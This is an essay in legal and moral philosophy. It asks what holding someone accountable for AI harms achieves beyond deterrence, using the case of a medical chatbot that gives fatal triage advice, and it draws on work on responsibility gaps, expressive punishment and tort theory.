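# What accountability for AI harms is worth beyond deterrence

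## What accountability could be worth if it prevented nothing

Accountability for AI harms means making a person or company answer when an AI system injures someone, through an explanation, an admission, a payment, public censure or punishment. Lawyers and policymakers usually defend it on the grounds that a company that expects to pay for injuries will build safer products. Many philosophers and legal scholars think it also does something for the people already harmed. This possible benefit is easier to see in a case where accountability would prevent no further harm.

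Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers medical questions. One evening a man of sixty tells it that he has a fever, is shivering and breathing fast, and feels somewhat confused. A doctor would suspect sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and would send him to hospital. The chatbot tells him to stay at home, drink fluids and see a doctor in two days if he feels no better. He dies the next night, and his daughter finds the conversation on his phone. By the time she writes to the company, it has withdrawn the product. Suppose also that nothing anyone does about this death will change how this company or anyone else behaves in future.

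The medical part of the story is realistic. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers collected 960 responses from the tool by giving it 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 different sets of circumstances. According to the abstract in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the tool underrated the urgency of 52% of the true emergencies. Pulse Today reported OpenAI's reply that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company keeps updating the model.

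If no one ever answers for the man's death, his daughter gets no account of why it happened, no admission and no money. Someone who cares only about future patients has to say that nothing important is missing, because we have stipulated that those patients will be no worse off without accountability. Many people will find that hard to accept. But it is difficult to say exactly what is missing, and whether providing it is worth the burden.

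### What the words mean

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists that consequences be possible because otherwise the actor is only handing out information. If the chatbot company posts a technical report about the death on its website and takes no questions, it has been transparent but not accountable in this sense.

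It also matters whom the company answers to. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) distinguishes reporting to whoever gave you a task from answering for a particular bad event. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect. The chatbot company could likewise satisfy its board and its insurer and still owe the daughter an answer.

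For a harm like this one, accountability means that a person or organisation has to answer for it, by explanation, admission, payment, censure or punishment. One possible result is deterrence, which means that people cause less harm in future because they expect consequences if they do. Answerability is a duty to explain to the harmed person what happened and why, whether or not those who owe the explanation are to blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or remedy it in some other way. Under strict liability, a company has that duty when its product causes harm, even if nobody proves it was careless. Punishment is a burden that an authority imposes on a wrongdoer for doing wrong.

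Blame is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Blame* (2014) treats it as a response to a moral agent who has acted badly, and sets aside the purely causal sense in which a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour. Philosophers disagree about what the response consists of. Some take it to be a judgement about the person, others an emotion such as resentment, and others a desire or a change in how one intends to treat the person. A fourth group defines blame by its function, such as protest, and counts any attitude that serves that function.

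In the chatbot case, these things can easily occur separately. The company can pay the daughter a large sum under a settlement that admits nothing, and she may still have no idea what went wrong. It can send an engineer to go through the records with her but pay her nothing. A court can order payment under strict liability without finding that anyone did wrong. A regulator can fine the company, and the money goes to the state. The daughter can blame the company for the rest of her life without the company ever hearing of it.

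Writers on AI disagree about whether accountability requires moral responsibility. Lechterman describes a prominent view that people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for, and cites Helen Nissenbaum against it. She holds that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, side with Nissenbaum's usage and give strict liability as an example. This usage suits the chatbot case better, since it leaves open whether anyone is to blame.

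### Holding future safety fixed

Accountability can also make the future safer in ways other than deterrence. An investigation may find the fault that produced the bad advice, and engineers elsewhere may learn from it. A court or regulator may take a dangerous product off the market. Like deterrence, these effects fall outside the question because they benefit future patients. The investigation would be just as useful if the man had ignored the chatbot, gone to hospital and lived. His death makes it more urgent, but its purpose doesn't include giving him or his daughter anything they are owed.

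One real lawsuit seeks both sorts of remedy. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) carries a Reuters report on Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT advised him to stay at home before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him. Winters wants damages, and he wants the court to order OpenAI to make its chatbot end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help and to pause a specialised health product until outsiders have audited its safety. If accountability prevented nothing, the two orders would be pointless, but the court would still have to decide the claim for damages, even though OpenAI has since retired the model Winters used.

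People can also learn from mistakes without blaming anyone, and sometimes they learn better that way. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, retells the philosopher Bruce Waller's account of Toyota, which once fired assembly workers for mistakes. Workers hid their mistakes, and the cars came out with multiple defects. Toyota then began to treat each reported error as useful information about the whole process, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller also reports that errors in air traffic control fell sharply after a similar change. Waller opposes blame, and neither account includes a comparison group. Still, they make it plausible that a society that cared only about safety would sometimes do best to blame nobody.

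We can therefore test any good that accountability might do by comparing two futures with exactly the same injuries, where somebody answers for the man's death in only one. If that future is still better in some respect, accountability is worth something beyond safety.

This condition never holds in real life, and people may struggle to keep it in mind. Someone who feels strongly that the company must not get away with it may still be picturing harm to the next patient, so a strong reaction to the case is weaker evidence than it seems. The test also does not settle how much safety effects matter in practice. They may well be the larger part of what accountability achieves.

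### Value in itself and other good effects

Accountability might be valuable in itself, because those responsible answer for the wrong and others treat the dead man as someone who counts. Or it might be valuable for effects other than safety. The daughter might feel relief and recover sooner, and people who hear of the case might keep their trust in courts and hospitals.

Small changes to the case separate the relief that accountability brings from whatever else it is worth. Suppose the man had no family or friends, and no member of the public ever learns of his death. Nobody is left to feel relief, so if it would still be wrong for the company to dismiss his death, the reason cannot lie in anyone's feelings. Now suppose he does have a daughter, as before, and the company calms her by blaming a junior engineer who had no part in the advice. She believes it and feels all the relief that accountability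 could have given her, but the company has committed a second wrong.

The two kinds of value need different evidence. Researchers can measure relief, recovery and trust by questioning harmed people before and after a response to the harm, or by comparing those who received an explanation with those who did not. These measurements cannot show that a response was just, even if nine in ten relatives feel better after an apology. A survey that asks directly what justice requires can only establish what the respondents believe.

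The evidence that accountability has value in itself has to come from argument. A philosopher can check whether the claim holds up across cases like the two above, and whether it follows from principles that people have other reasons to accept. Something else, such as a taste for revenge, may also explain the same reactions. Such arguments rarely settle a matter as conclusively as a good trial can. A reader could reasonably conclude that accountability has good effects but no value in itself. Accountability could also have value in itself despite bad effects. A hearing might be so painful that the daughter would have been happier without it, and her father might still have been owed it.

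### Why AI makes the question harder

The discussion so far would apply equally if a careless doctor, rather than a chatbot, had caused the harm. With an AI system, it is harder to find a person who did wrong, and there may not be one.

Many people contributed to the chatbot's reply. Some gathered its training text, some rated its answers during training, and some chose the release date. Novelli and colleagues compare this to the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can pick out individual responsibilities. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) quotes an example from before modern AI, Philip Pettit's case of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault.

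AI adds behaviour that nobody intended or could have predicted in detail. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) first set out this worry. It argues that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The operating manual for an ordinary machine sets out what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the user. A user who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible and society shares the cost, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole.

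Matthias then supposes that the vehicle learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and steers by them. Again it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on data the machine had gathered on Mars. Other examples include a lift that adapts to traffic in its building and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that takes up galloping to save its battery and injures a child. The general argument has five steps:

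1. As programming moves from written instructions to trained networks, programmers lose control over the product and can no longer read it to check for errors.
2. The machine's surroundings increasingly shape what it does.
3. A machine that has to adapt must learn while in use, and so must make mistakes while in use.
4. Human supervision is often impossible, because the machine has more information or works too fast, or else it costs too much.
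5. Society cannot do without such machines.

Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to be fairly responsible. This is the responsibility gap.

The argument only partly fits the chatbot. Nobody wrote the fatal reply, and nobody could have found it by inspecting the network. But if the network stopped learning before release, the chatbot did not pick up its error from users, and the company could have tested for it, much as the Mount Sinai researchers did. Matthias replies that a statistic about how often a machine performs well is no guarantee against a particular error, and so does not help to assign responsibility. That seems too quick, because people do blame those who knowingly risk others' lives, even when nobody could have predicted who would die. Matthias comes close to granting this in a footnote, which allows that the lift's maker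 might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of its dangers. Peter Königs, in Da Silva's summary, goes further and calls the gap a "philosophical mirage".

In a careless version of the case, the company knew that its chatbot missed many emergencies and released it anyway, so it is fairly clear whom to blame. In a careful version, the company tested the chatbot thoroughly, warned users clearly and had good reason to think it safer than the advice they would otherwise get, but the man still died. The careful version meets three conditions for a responsibility gap that Da Silva takes from Johannes Himmelreich: something that is an agent only in a minimal sense did the act, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been responsible. A nurse who gave the same advice by telephone would have to answer for it. A storm leaves no such gap, because it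 is not an agent even in the minimal sense.

Law alone may not close the gap. A court can make the careful company pay, but as Da Silva points out, treating someone as responsible does not make them responsible. The daughter could receive compensation and still be right that nobody has borne the responsibility she thinks someone should bear.

### What blame is for

How much a gap matters depends on what blame would have achieved. Gogoshin lists the functions philosophers have assigned to blame. The right-hand column below applies the test of holding future safety fixed, which is not part of Gogoshin's argument.

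| Function | How blame serves it | What is left with safety fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Better behaviour | People avoid wrongdoing because they expect blame or punishment | Nothing |
| Moral agency | Other people's resentment or gratitude teaches a person to notice moral reasons | Nothing, unless a better character is good for its own sake |
| Moral address | The blamer demands proper regard and hopes for remorse | The remorse, and a shared understanding of the wrong |
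| Protest and changed relationships | The blamer rejects the idea that the treatment was acceptable, and may alter the relationship | Nearly all of it |
| Shaping norms | People work out what they owe each other, including what a wrongdoer now owes | The duties to the person already harmed |
| Retribution | The wrongdoer suffers in return for the wrong | All of it, if it is a good at all |
| Taking responsibility | Someone explains, apologises, repairs and undertakes to reform | Everything but the reform |

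Gogoshin, who is sceptical of blame, reduces the list to two main functions: encouraging responsible behaviour, which prevents harm, and carrying out the duties that a wrong creates, which repairs it. The test excludes prevention. Repair covers explanation, apology and payment well enough, but protest fits less easily, because the daughter who insists that her father should not have been treated like this may not be asking anyone to repair anything. Retribution does not fit under repair either, and Gogoshin denies that it is good in itself.

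The functions also differ in whether they need a guilty party. Remorse and retribution do, and so does protest in its usual form, so they don't properly apply in the careful version of the case. Explanation and repair need only somebody with a close enough connection to the harm. Gogoshin reports a proposal by Maximilian Kiener that those involved in developing and using an AI system take on answerability for what it does. They would explain their conduct, apologise, and check on the people harmed afterwards. The careful company could do all of this for the daughter even though it did nothing wrong.

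## Public condemnation of the wrong

In the careless version of the case, where the company knowingly released a dangerous chatbot, a court or regulator can publicly declare that the company wronged the dead man. This does something for him that neither an explanation nor a payment does. According to expressive theories of law, a legal response matters partly because of what the authorities express through it about the wrong and the person who suffered it. Philosophers have developed this idea most fully for criminal punishment.

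In "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishment from mere penalties such as parking tickets. In both cases the authorities impose a burden on someone for breaking a rule, but when they punish they also express resentment and disapproval of what the offender did. Nathan Hanna, a critic of expressive justifications of punishment, notes that Feinberg defined legal punishment as including both hard treatment and condemnation.

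Primoratz (1989), in *Punishment as Language*, lists four things that Feinberg thought punishment could do only because it condemns. It lets a state disavow the crime with authority, symbolically refuse to go along with it, uphold the law that the offender broke, and, by blaming the culprit, clear anyone else under suspicion. Feinberg's example of disavowal is a military pilot who fires on another country's aeroplane over international waters. The other country protests and demands that the pilot's government punish him. Punishing him makes clear that he had no right to fire and that his government does not condone what he did. If the government does nothing, people will reasonably conclude that it approves. Part of the value is practical, since a convincing disavowal may prevent a war, but the protest is about something that has already happened.

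A state has less to disavow when a private company's chatbot kills someone, because the company was not acting on the state's behalf. Still, the state lets the company sell the product and decides whether to investigate the death, so its silence could look like acceptance. Feinberg's point about clearing the innocent applies more directly. If the company has blamed an innocent junior engineer, a court that finds the company at fault also clears the engineer.

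### How a wrong demeans its victim

Feinberg's four functions mostly concern the state and the public, whereas Jean Hampton, another American philosopher, focused on the victim. *Correcting Harms Versus Righting Wrongs* (Hampton, 1992) distinguishes the harm a person suffers, such as an injury or a financial loss, from the wrong, which is treating the person as worth less than they are. Compensation deals with the harm. Hampton argues that dealing with the wrong requires the state to deny the wrongdoer's claim to be worth more than the victim, which it does by punishing.

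Hampton's account does not require wrongdoers to intend a message. *The Natural Meaning of Crime and Punishment* (Vogt 2021) explains that Hampton drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's concept of natural meaning, in which dark clouds mean rain even though nobody uses them as a signal. Likewise, a burglar who has never thought about the householder can show, by breaking in, how little the householder counts in the burglar's plans.

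*Treating Wrongs as Wrongs* (Hershovitz, 2017) describes a case, *Alcorn v. Mitchell*, in which the wrongdoer did intend the message. Alcorn had sued Mitchell and lost. As soon as the court adjourned, he spat in Mitchell's face. The crowd urged Mitchell to kill him, but Mitchell sued instead. The jury awarded him $2,000, which the judge cut to $1,000. Measured against the country's output per head, that would be more than $250,000 today. In 1872 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the award, even though Mitchell had no lost wages or medical bills. It reasoned that without generous damages people would have to resort to violence "as the only means of redress".

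The court may have feared that people would go on insulting Mitchell if he did nothing. Hershovitz doubts this was its main concern, because the crowd had taken Mitchell's side and because redress concerns an insult already suffered. Alcorn was at least 25 times as rich as Mitchell, and by spitting on him he told everyone present that he was above Mitchell. On this reading, the jury and the court rejected that claim.

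Alcorn meant to show his contempt, whereas the chatbot company had never heard of the man who died, and probably nobody there wished him harm. If condemnation is a response to an insult, someone has to explain how the company insulted him.

### Attitudes that no individual holds

Anderson and Pildes (2000), in *Expressive Theories of Law*, offer an explanation that distinguishes expression from communication. People express a state of mind when it shows in what they say or do. They communicate it when they express it with the intention that others recognise it by recognising that intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her plan to steal a purse, though she does not want to communicate it.

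People can also express attitudes they do not know they have, or do not have at all. Teenagers who honk a car horn late at night may only be calling a friend, but they express a lack of consideration for the neighbours, because they did not treat the neighbours' sleep as a reason to be quiet. Lawmakers who feel no contempt for black people still express it if they deny black people the vote to please white voters. Anderson and Pildes hold that an act's meaning depends on how the act fits with the community's other norms and practices. Most people in the community may not have noticed that meaning yet. Men in American offices used to routinely compliment female colleagues on their looks, and Anderson and Pildes argue that this was insulting before people generally recognised it as an insult.

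On their account, a group has an attitude if and only if its members are jointly committed to expressing it as a body. Suppose everyone on a street dislikes one resident, but they have agreed to keep personal dislikes out of their block association's decisions. The association can then be friendly to this resident even though none of its members is.

Suppose the committee that approved a company's chatbot agreed to treat missed emergencies only as a risk to the company's reputation. Each member may be kind in private life, but together they expressed disregard for the people who would ask the chatbot for help. This is true whether or not the chatbot has attitudes of its own.

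Anderson and Pildes say that a person suffers an expressive harm when others treat her according to principles that express a wrong attitude towards her. If your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn, you suffer both the litter and their rudeness. If the wind knocks over their bin and blows the bottles across, you have the same litter, but nobody has been rude to you. The careful company, which tested its chatbot thoroughly and warned users clearly, resembles the neighbours whose bin blew over. The man's death is just as terrible, but it does not show that the company thought little of him.

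### From punishment to private lawsuits

The dead man's daughter usually cannot prosecute the company, but she may be able to sue it. Most such suits fall under tort law, which lets people seek money from, or occasionally a court order against, those who injured them. Legal scholars have mostly treated tort law as a way of moving money, either to encourage sensible precautions or to repair losses. Hershovitz argues that courts also use it to make a public statement about the wrong.

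Courts cannot be condemning every defendant who loses. Strict liability reaches defendants who behaved reasonably, and even a suit for carelessness can succeed against someone who, through no fault of their own, could not meet the required standard. Hershovitz therefore settles on a more modest message, that the defendant wronged the plaintiff. He is inclined to see this judgment as the main purpose of the suit and the payment as serving it, though others may find the message true but trivial, and see the judgment as only a step towards making the defendant pay.

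Benjamin Zipursky, a legal scholar who reviewed the essay for *Jotwell* in 2018, recounts one of its main examples. Rose Kresin, aged 73, was crossing a Sears car park when an employee backed a van over her. The accident left her blind and in a wheelchair, and the court ordered Sears to pay $16.5 million. The employee was careless and bore her no ill will, but on Hershovitz's account, someone who reverses without looking properly acts as though he need not watch out for other people. No sum could restore Kresin's sight, but by awarding a large one, the court made clear that her injuries were the driver's responsibility and that her community did not accept what happened to her.

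Applied to the careless chatbot company, the whole mechanism runs as follows:

1. The company releases the chatbot although it knows about the missed emergencies, and so treats its users' lives as counting for less than they do.
2. If no authority responds, the community seems to accept that the company may treat people this way.
3. A court hears both sides and finds that the company wronged the man.
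4. The court attaches a consequence heavy enough for people to take the finding seriously.
5. In doing so, it rejects in the community's name the idea that his life counted for little.

The worry about what the community accepts can include a concern for prevention, since a company that gets away with this once may do it again. If future safety is held constant, the worry has to be about the man who died and how his community regards him now. Psychologists can test whether condemnation changes how people see a victim's standing, but the theory also implies that a community can owe him condemnation even if it changes no one's opinion.

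### Why meaning should matter apart from its effects

In *Expressive theories of law* (2000), the critique that Anderson and Pildes were answering, the legal scholar Matthew Adler doubts the expressive theorists' claim that the meaning of an official act bears on whether the act is right, apart from what it causes. Everyone agrees that what officials say has effects, and a utilitarian who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible will tell an official to say whatever achieves that. Adler points out that Cass Sunstein, an early sympathiser, had already drawn back from the expressive claim. Some people object to emissions trading because the state "says" through it that clean air is an ordinary good with a price. Sunstein did not think this a good objection if trading saves billions of dollars and protects the environment equally well.

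Anderson and Pildes report that Adler reviews the considerations that could plausibly make an act right or wrong, such as welfare and desert, and finds that almost none, except the rule against lying, depends on what the act expresses. If Adler is right, the daughter's relief and public trust still count in favour of condemnation, but the message has no value of its own. He also attributes to expressive theorists the view that punishing a crime expresses condemnation in the same way as saying "this crime is wrong", which would mean that the state could express the same condemnation for much less money by just saying those words.

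Anderson and Pildes reply that nobody holds such a view. If a judge told a convict that his crime was horrific and that the state condemned him for it, and then let him go, the public would conclude that the judge did not mean it. Words alone do not adequately express condemnation when everyone knows what the authorities do if they are serious. In a later reply, Adler agrees that the two sides had "failed to join issue", because he had set out to criticise only theories about the linguistic meaning of legal decisions, while Anderson and Pildes were defending something broader.

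This leaves the harder part of the challenge open. Suppose again that the man had no family or friends, and that a prosecutor closes the file on his death because nobody will ever complain. The prosecutor has treated him as someone who does not matter, which seems wrong even though it has no further effects. Now suppose the prosecutor closes the file because the same staff are needed for a case in which they can save lives. That reason does not belittle the dead man. Anderson and Pildes can explain the difference because they hold that the state must not act on reasons that express the wrong attitude towards people. They expressly deny that the state should try to maximize proper expression.

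So the theory supports a duty not to dismiss a death for bad reasons better than it supports a duty to condemn every wrong. A sceptic could add that the first prosecutor's fault was treating one citizen as less important than others, and that talk of expression only describes the same fault in other words. Anderson and Pildes partly concede this when they say that expressivism is not an independent moral philosophy and must take its content from other values, such as equal respect.

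### Respect for people killed by machines

The same dispute arose over AI weapons. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons in war is unethical because, when one of them kills civilians, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. In the central passage, which Königs (2022) quotes in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Sparrow wrote that the least we owe our enemies is to allow that their lives are worth enough for someone to accept responsibility for their deaths. If we fail to do this, he wrote, we treat them "like vermin".

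Most theorists of just war accept three rules for fighting. Armies may intentionally attack only military targets, must keep the unintended harm they foresee in proportion to the military advantage, and must use the least harmful means that will work. Königs points out that an army could obey all three while using weapons for whose actions nobody is responsible. Sparrow therefore needs a further rule, that someone must be responsible for the deaths, and has to base it on respect.

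Königs thinks respect is too weak a reason to give up autonomous weapons. If an army could either show respect by giving them up or save a single life by using them, he argues, it should obviously save the life. There are also other ways to show respect, such as governments building monuments to the people their autonomous weapons killed, or commanders holding an occasional minute's silence. Perhaps the most powerful way to respect civilians is to do everything possible to avoid killing them, which may require autonomous weapons if those make fewer mistakes. Sparrow accepts that the absence of anyone responsible expresses disrespect only by convention, and Königs says we should change or ignore a convention that gets in the way of something beneficial. He means the same reasoning to apply to self-driving cars and robots at work.

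Weighing accountability against lives is hard to resist when deciding whether to use a machine, but it is much less helpful in deciding what to do after the machine has killed someone. If holding someone accountable would not affect future safety, no lives depend on it, so even a weak reason can settle the matter, and Königs allows that respect may be such a reason. In practice, the comparison still applies on a smaller scale, because the money and staff used for a trial could sometimes save lives elsewhere.

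Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, raises a different objection to Königs. Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are common but argues that, if they exist, we need not worry much about them. Champagne thinks this combination makes no sense. Nobody who understands the word "calamity" can accept that one has happened and add that it bothered no one. Likewise, Champagne argues, responsibility is good and a gap is its absence, so anyone who admits the gap has admitted a problem. The contradiction would be plain if Matthias had called it "the responsibility problem". Königs anticipated this objection and says that if the badness is part of the definition, he will deny that there are any gaps.

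That exchange is mostly about how to use a word. It does not settle whether it is bad that nobody can fairly be blamed for a man's death. Champagne's reasons for calling responsibility good also depend heavily on prevention. He compares autonomous robots to sociopaths, who are not affected by our usual blame and punishment, but this comparison is no longer persuasive once we assume future safety is the same either way. He does not address what Königs says about monuments or conventions.

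### What a memorial leaves out

A memorial to the man who died could truthfully express that his life mattered. Towns put up memorials to people who drowned in floods, and nobody takes them as accusations. A court that finds wrongdoing also names a defendant, states what the defendant did, and declares that the defendant had no right to do it, after giving the defendant a chance to answer the evidence. In Hampton's terms, a memorial affirms the victim's worth but leaves the wrongdoer's denial of it unanswered. It also does not clear the junior engineer. The inscription could name the company and describe its fault, but somebody would first have to establish both, so the memorial could not replace a finding of wrongdoing.

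Who pays for the tribute also matters. If the company donates a bench in the man's memory and admits nothing, his daughter may well feel worse. Anderson and Pildes distinguish professing an attitude from expressing it. They imagine a well-meaning state that puts up signs at public toilets telling Jews they are welcome. The state professes welcome but may express unease about their presence.

Königs is right that conventions can change. Anderson and Pildes agree that the forms of punishment that properly express condemnation vary with culture, and Chau (2016), in *Bennett's Expressive Justification of Punishment*, argues that the philosopher Christopher Bennett fails to show that punishment is the only adequate symbol of condemnation. There could be a society where a public inquiry without a penalty condemns a company as effectively as a conviction does elsewhere.

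But a society cannot easily change what one response means while its other responses stay the same. If a nurse gives fatal advice by telephone, people expect someone to investigate and, if the nurse was careless, to say so. If a careless company's chatbot gives the same advice and the authorities say nothing and put up a plaque, the contrast with the nurse's case suggests that this death matters less, whatever they write on the plaque. To remove that suggestion, the society would also have to change how it responds to the nurse. In any case, a new convention would come too late for the daughter.

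### When nobody did wrong

Memorials are a much better substitute for condemnation in the version of the case where the company was careful. The company did not treat the man's life as unimportant, so a court has no such attitude to reject and would be saying something false if it condemned the company. All that is left to express is that the man mattered and that his death is a loss, and a memorial can express both.

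Königs offers monuments only for cases of this kind. He insists that a responsibility gap cannot plausibly arise where someone acted carelessly or maliciously. In his example, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. She is to blame when it injures bystanders. His remarks about monuments therefore do not count against condemning the careless chatbot company.

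Champagne disagrees about the engineer. He argues that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does, so even a company run by perfectly moral people would have no control over it after release. Yet he also says that people can refrain from releasing such machines, which suggests that releasing one can itself be wrong. Sparrow could make a similar point about weapons. If it is disrespectful to send out a machine knowing that nobody will be responsible for the deaths it causes, then whoever sent it out has done something wrong and can be condemned for it.

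Someone who volunteers to take the blame cannot fill the gap left when nobody did wrong. Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person could accept blame in advance for what an autonomous machine does, and *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (Kiener, 2022) examines whether people can take responsibility by a speech act alone. Volunteering may make someone answerable, but it cannot make them guilty. If the careful company's chief executive offered to take the blame, a court that accepted the offer would be condemning an innocent person.

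Strict liability falls in between. Hershovitz maintains that a wrong with a good excuse is still a wrong, because it breaches someone's right, even if it does not call for condemnation. On this view, a court could tell the daughter that the careful company had wronged her father, provided he had a right not to be harmed by its product however careful it was. The difficulty, for Zipursky, is that if the defendant's conduct need not express disrespect, the court is not correcting a demeaning message. The explanation that fitted Alcorn and the van driver then no longer applies. The court can still affirm that the father had a right, but this says less than correcting a demeaning message would.

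Pomona College's *The Expressive Theory*, a set of course notes on Feinberg, gives his explanation of why people tolerate strict liability when the sanction is a fine but not when it is prison. Feinberg regarded fines as mere penalties, which lack the condemnation that prison carries. Imposing a burden on a blameless person is less unfair if it doesn't also label them a criminal.

### When a payment looks like a price

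This creates a problem for condemning a company, which cannot go to prison. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, whose work Adler discusses, argued that when a court merely fines an offender, the public may take this to mean that people can do such things if they pay. A company that earns billions from a chatbot could treat a fine for a death as a running cost, and the dead man's daughter could reasonably conclude that the state had put a price on her father's life.

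A bigger fine helps to condemn a wrong, but even a fine that is small relative to the wrongdoer's wealth can condemn it clearly. The $1,000 that Alcorn paid was at most 2% of his fortune, yet the court's condemnation was clear, because it had described his act as "one of the greatest indignity" and the sum was enormous for an injury that had cost Mitchell no money. A regulator that wants to condemn the chatbot company can likewise publish its reasons, state plainly what the company did wrong, and set the fine by the seriousness of the wrong. If it announces only an amount, people have little to judge that amount by except the company's ability to pay.

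A confidential settlement provides even less public condemnation. The company pays, usually without admitting anything, and no judge or jury decides whether it did wrong. Most tort cases settle, and companies have settled lawsuits over chatbots too. Zipursky presents this as a dilemma for Hershovitz's theory that tort law sends a message condemning wrongs. If the theory covers confidential settlements, the supposed message has no audience beyond the parties. If it covers only cases that reach a verdict, it explains a very small part of tort law. Hershovitz replies that the parties are an important audience, and that the few cases that go to trial matter more because they influence how so many others settle.

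The reply about the parties works only if the daughter can tell from the payment that the company accepts it wronged her father. But the company may have paid to avoid a trial, and nothing in the agreement lets her tell the difference. Zipursky himself doesn't find settlements puzzling, because he values private lawsuits mainly for the power they give injured people, not for any message from the court. The daughter could use that power to refuse to settle without a public admission, though the company may well offer her more money to forgo one.

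## The harmed person's own claim to redress

If the chatbot company wronged the man who died, it may owe something to him and his family in particular, even if the public never hears of the case. Philosophers of private law have developed this idea, mostly with ordinary accidents in mind, but they disagree about whether the company owes the family repair, has to submit to the daughter's lawsuit, or has to give her an answer.

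The way tort law works counts in favour of the view that harmed people have their own claim to redress. The state decides whether to prosecute a crime and keeps any fine, but victims or their survivors decide whether to bring a tort suit and keep any damages. If tort law's only purpose were to discourage carelessness, it would be odd to let almost nobody else sue. An economist can reply that victims have the best information and the strongest motive, so enforcement costs less when it is left to them. But that reply is about prevention, so it no longer applies once we hold future safety fixed.

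### A duty to repair

Corrective justice is the principle that whoever wrongfully causes a loss has a duty to the victim to repair it. In the 1980s, Ernest Weinrib and Jules Coleman developed the first modern accounts of tort law based on this principle. Weinrib treats the wrongdoer's misconduct and the victim's injury as two sides of one injustice, which a court corrects by making the wrongdoer pay the victim.

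Coleman separates two duties, as Darwall and Darwall (2011) explain in *Civil Recourse as Mutual Accountability*. Everyone has a duty not to injure others in certain ways, and anyone who breaches it and causes a loss then has a second duty to repair that loss. Neither duty depends on blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes an English farmer whose hayrick caught fire and set a neighbour's cottages alight. People had warned him about the hayrick, and his attempt to make it safer made it more dangerous. The court accepted that he had done his honest best but still held him liable, because a reasonable person would have done better.

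Suppose a charity compensates the daughter in the chatbot case for everything she has lost. Simons (1992) notes that Coleman separates why a defendant should pay from why a plaintiff should recover. The charity's payment gives the daughter her recovery but does not address why the company should pay. The company may now owe the money to the charity, and it still cannot claim to have made amends for what it did.

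How much this matters depends on the version of the theory. Coleman once wrote that "tort law is about messes" and that a court only has to decide who cleans them up. If a stranger has already repaired the loss, the wrongdoer seems to owe less on Coleman's account than on Weinrib's, which treats the injustice as lying between the wrongdoer and the victim. Both accounts are also harder to apply when the loss is a death, because no payment repairs it.

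### A power to sue

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky think corrective justice has the wrong emphasis. In *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020), they argue that anyone mistreated in a way the law forbids is entitled to respond through the courts, which they call civil recourse.

They differ from Coleman most clearly on what a careless company owes right after the death. Under corrective justice, it already owes the family money. Under civil recourse theory, as Oberdiek explains in a 2020 review of *Recognizing Wrongs*, it does not yet have a duty to compensate anyone. The daughter has instead gained a power, meaning an ability to change the company's legal position. She can make it answer her allegation in court, and the court can order a remedy if she proves it. She may also settle or do nothing. The court aims to award a fair and reasonable sum and does not claim to make her whole, which suits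 a death better than the language of repair does.

Goldberg and Zipursky take a political argument for this power from John Locke. The state forbids people to take revenge or seize compensation for themselves. Nobody would have reason to accept its authority if it offered nothing in return, so it has to give victims a way to obtain satisfaction from those who wronged them.

This shows that the state owes victims something, but not clearly a right to sue. A state could prosecute careless companies and pay bereaved families from a fund. The daughter would then get a public finding and money, and would lack only control over the case. Whether that is an important loss depends on why she should have that control.

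### Standing to demand an answer

The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that some wrongs are also wrongs to a particular person. To show the difference, he and his co-author Julian Darwall adapt an imaginary society from Feinberg, where people agree that it is wrong to step on others' feet but nobody has any special say over their own. If you stepped on my foot there, anyone could criticise you, and my criticism would count for no more than theirs. I could not have given you permission beforehand or forgiven you afterwards.

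In our society, a person who has been wronged has what Darwall and Darwall call individual authority. This includes the standing to complain, to seek an apology or compensation, and to forgive, and the victim can choose whether to use it. Everyone else may blame the wrongdoer, but only as a member of the community. Criminal law gives effect to the community's authority, and tort law to the victim's.

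An answer therefore has to be addressed to the person who is owed it. A victim who finds sincere remorse in the wrongdoer's diary has not received an apology. Likewise, the company's engineers have not yet answered the daughter by admitting their mistakes in an internal report.

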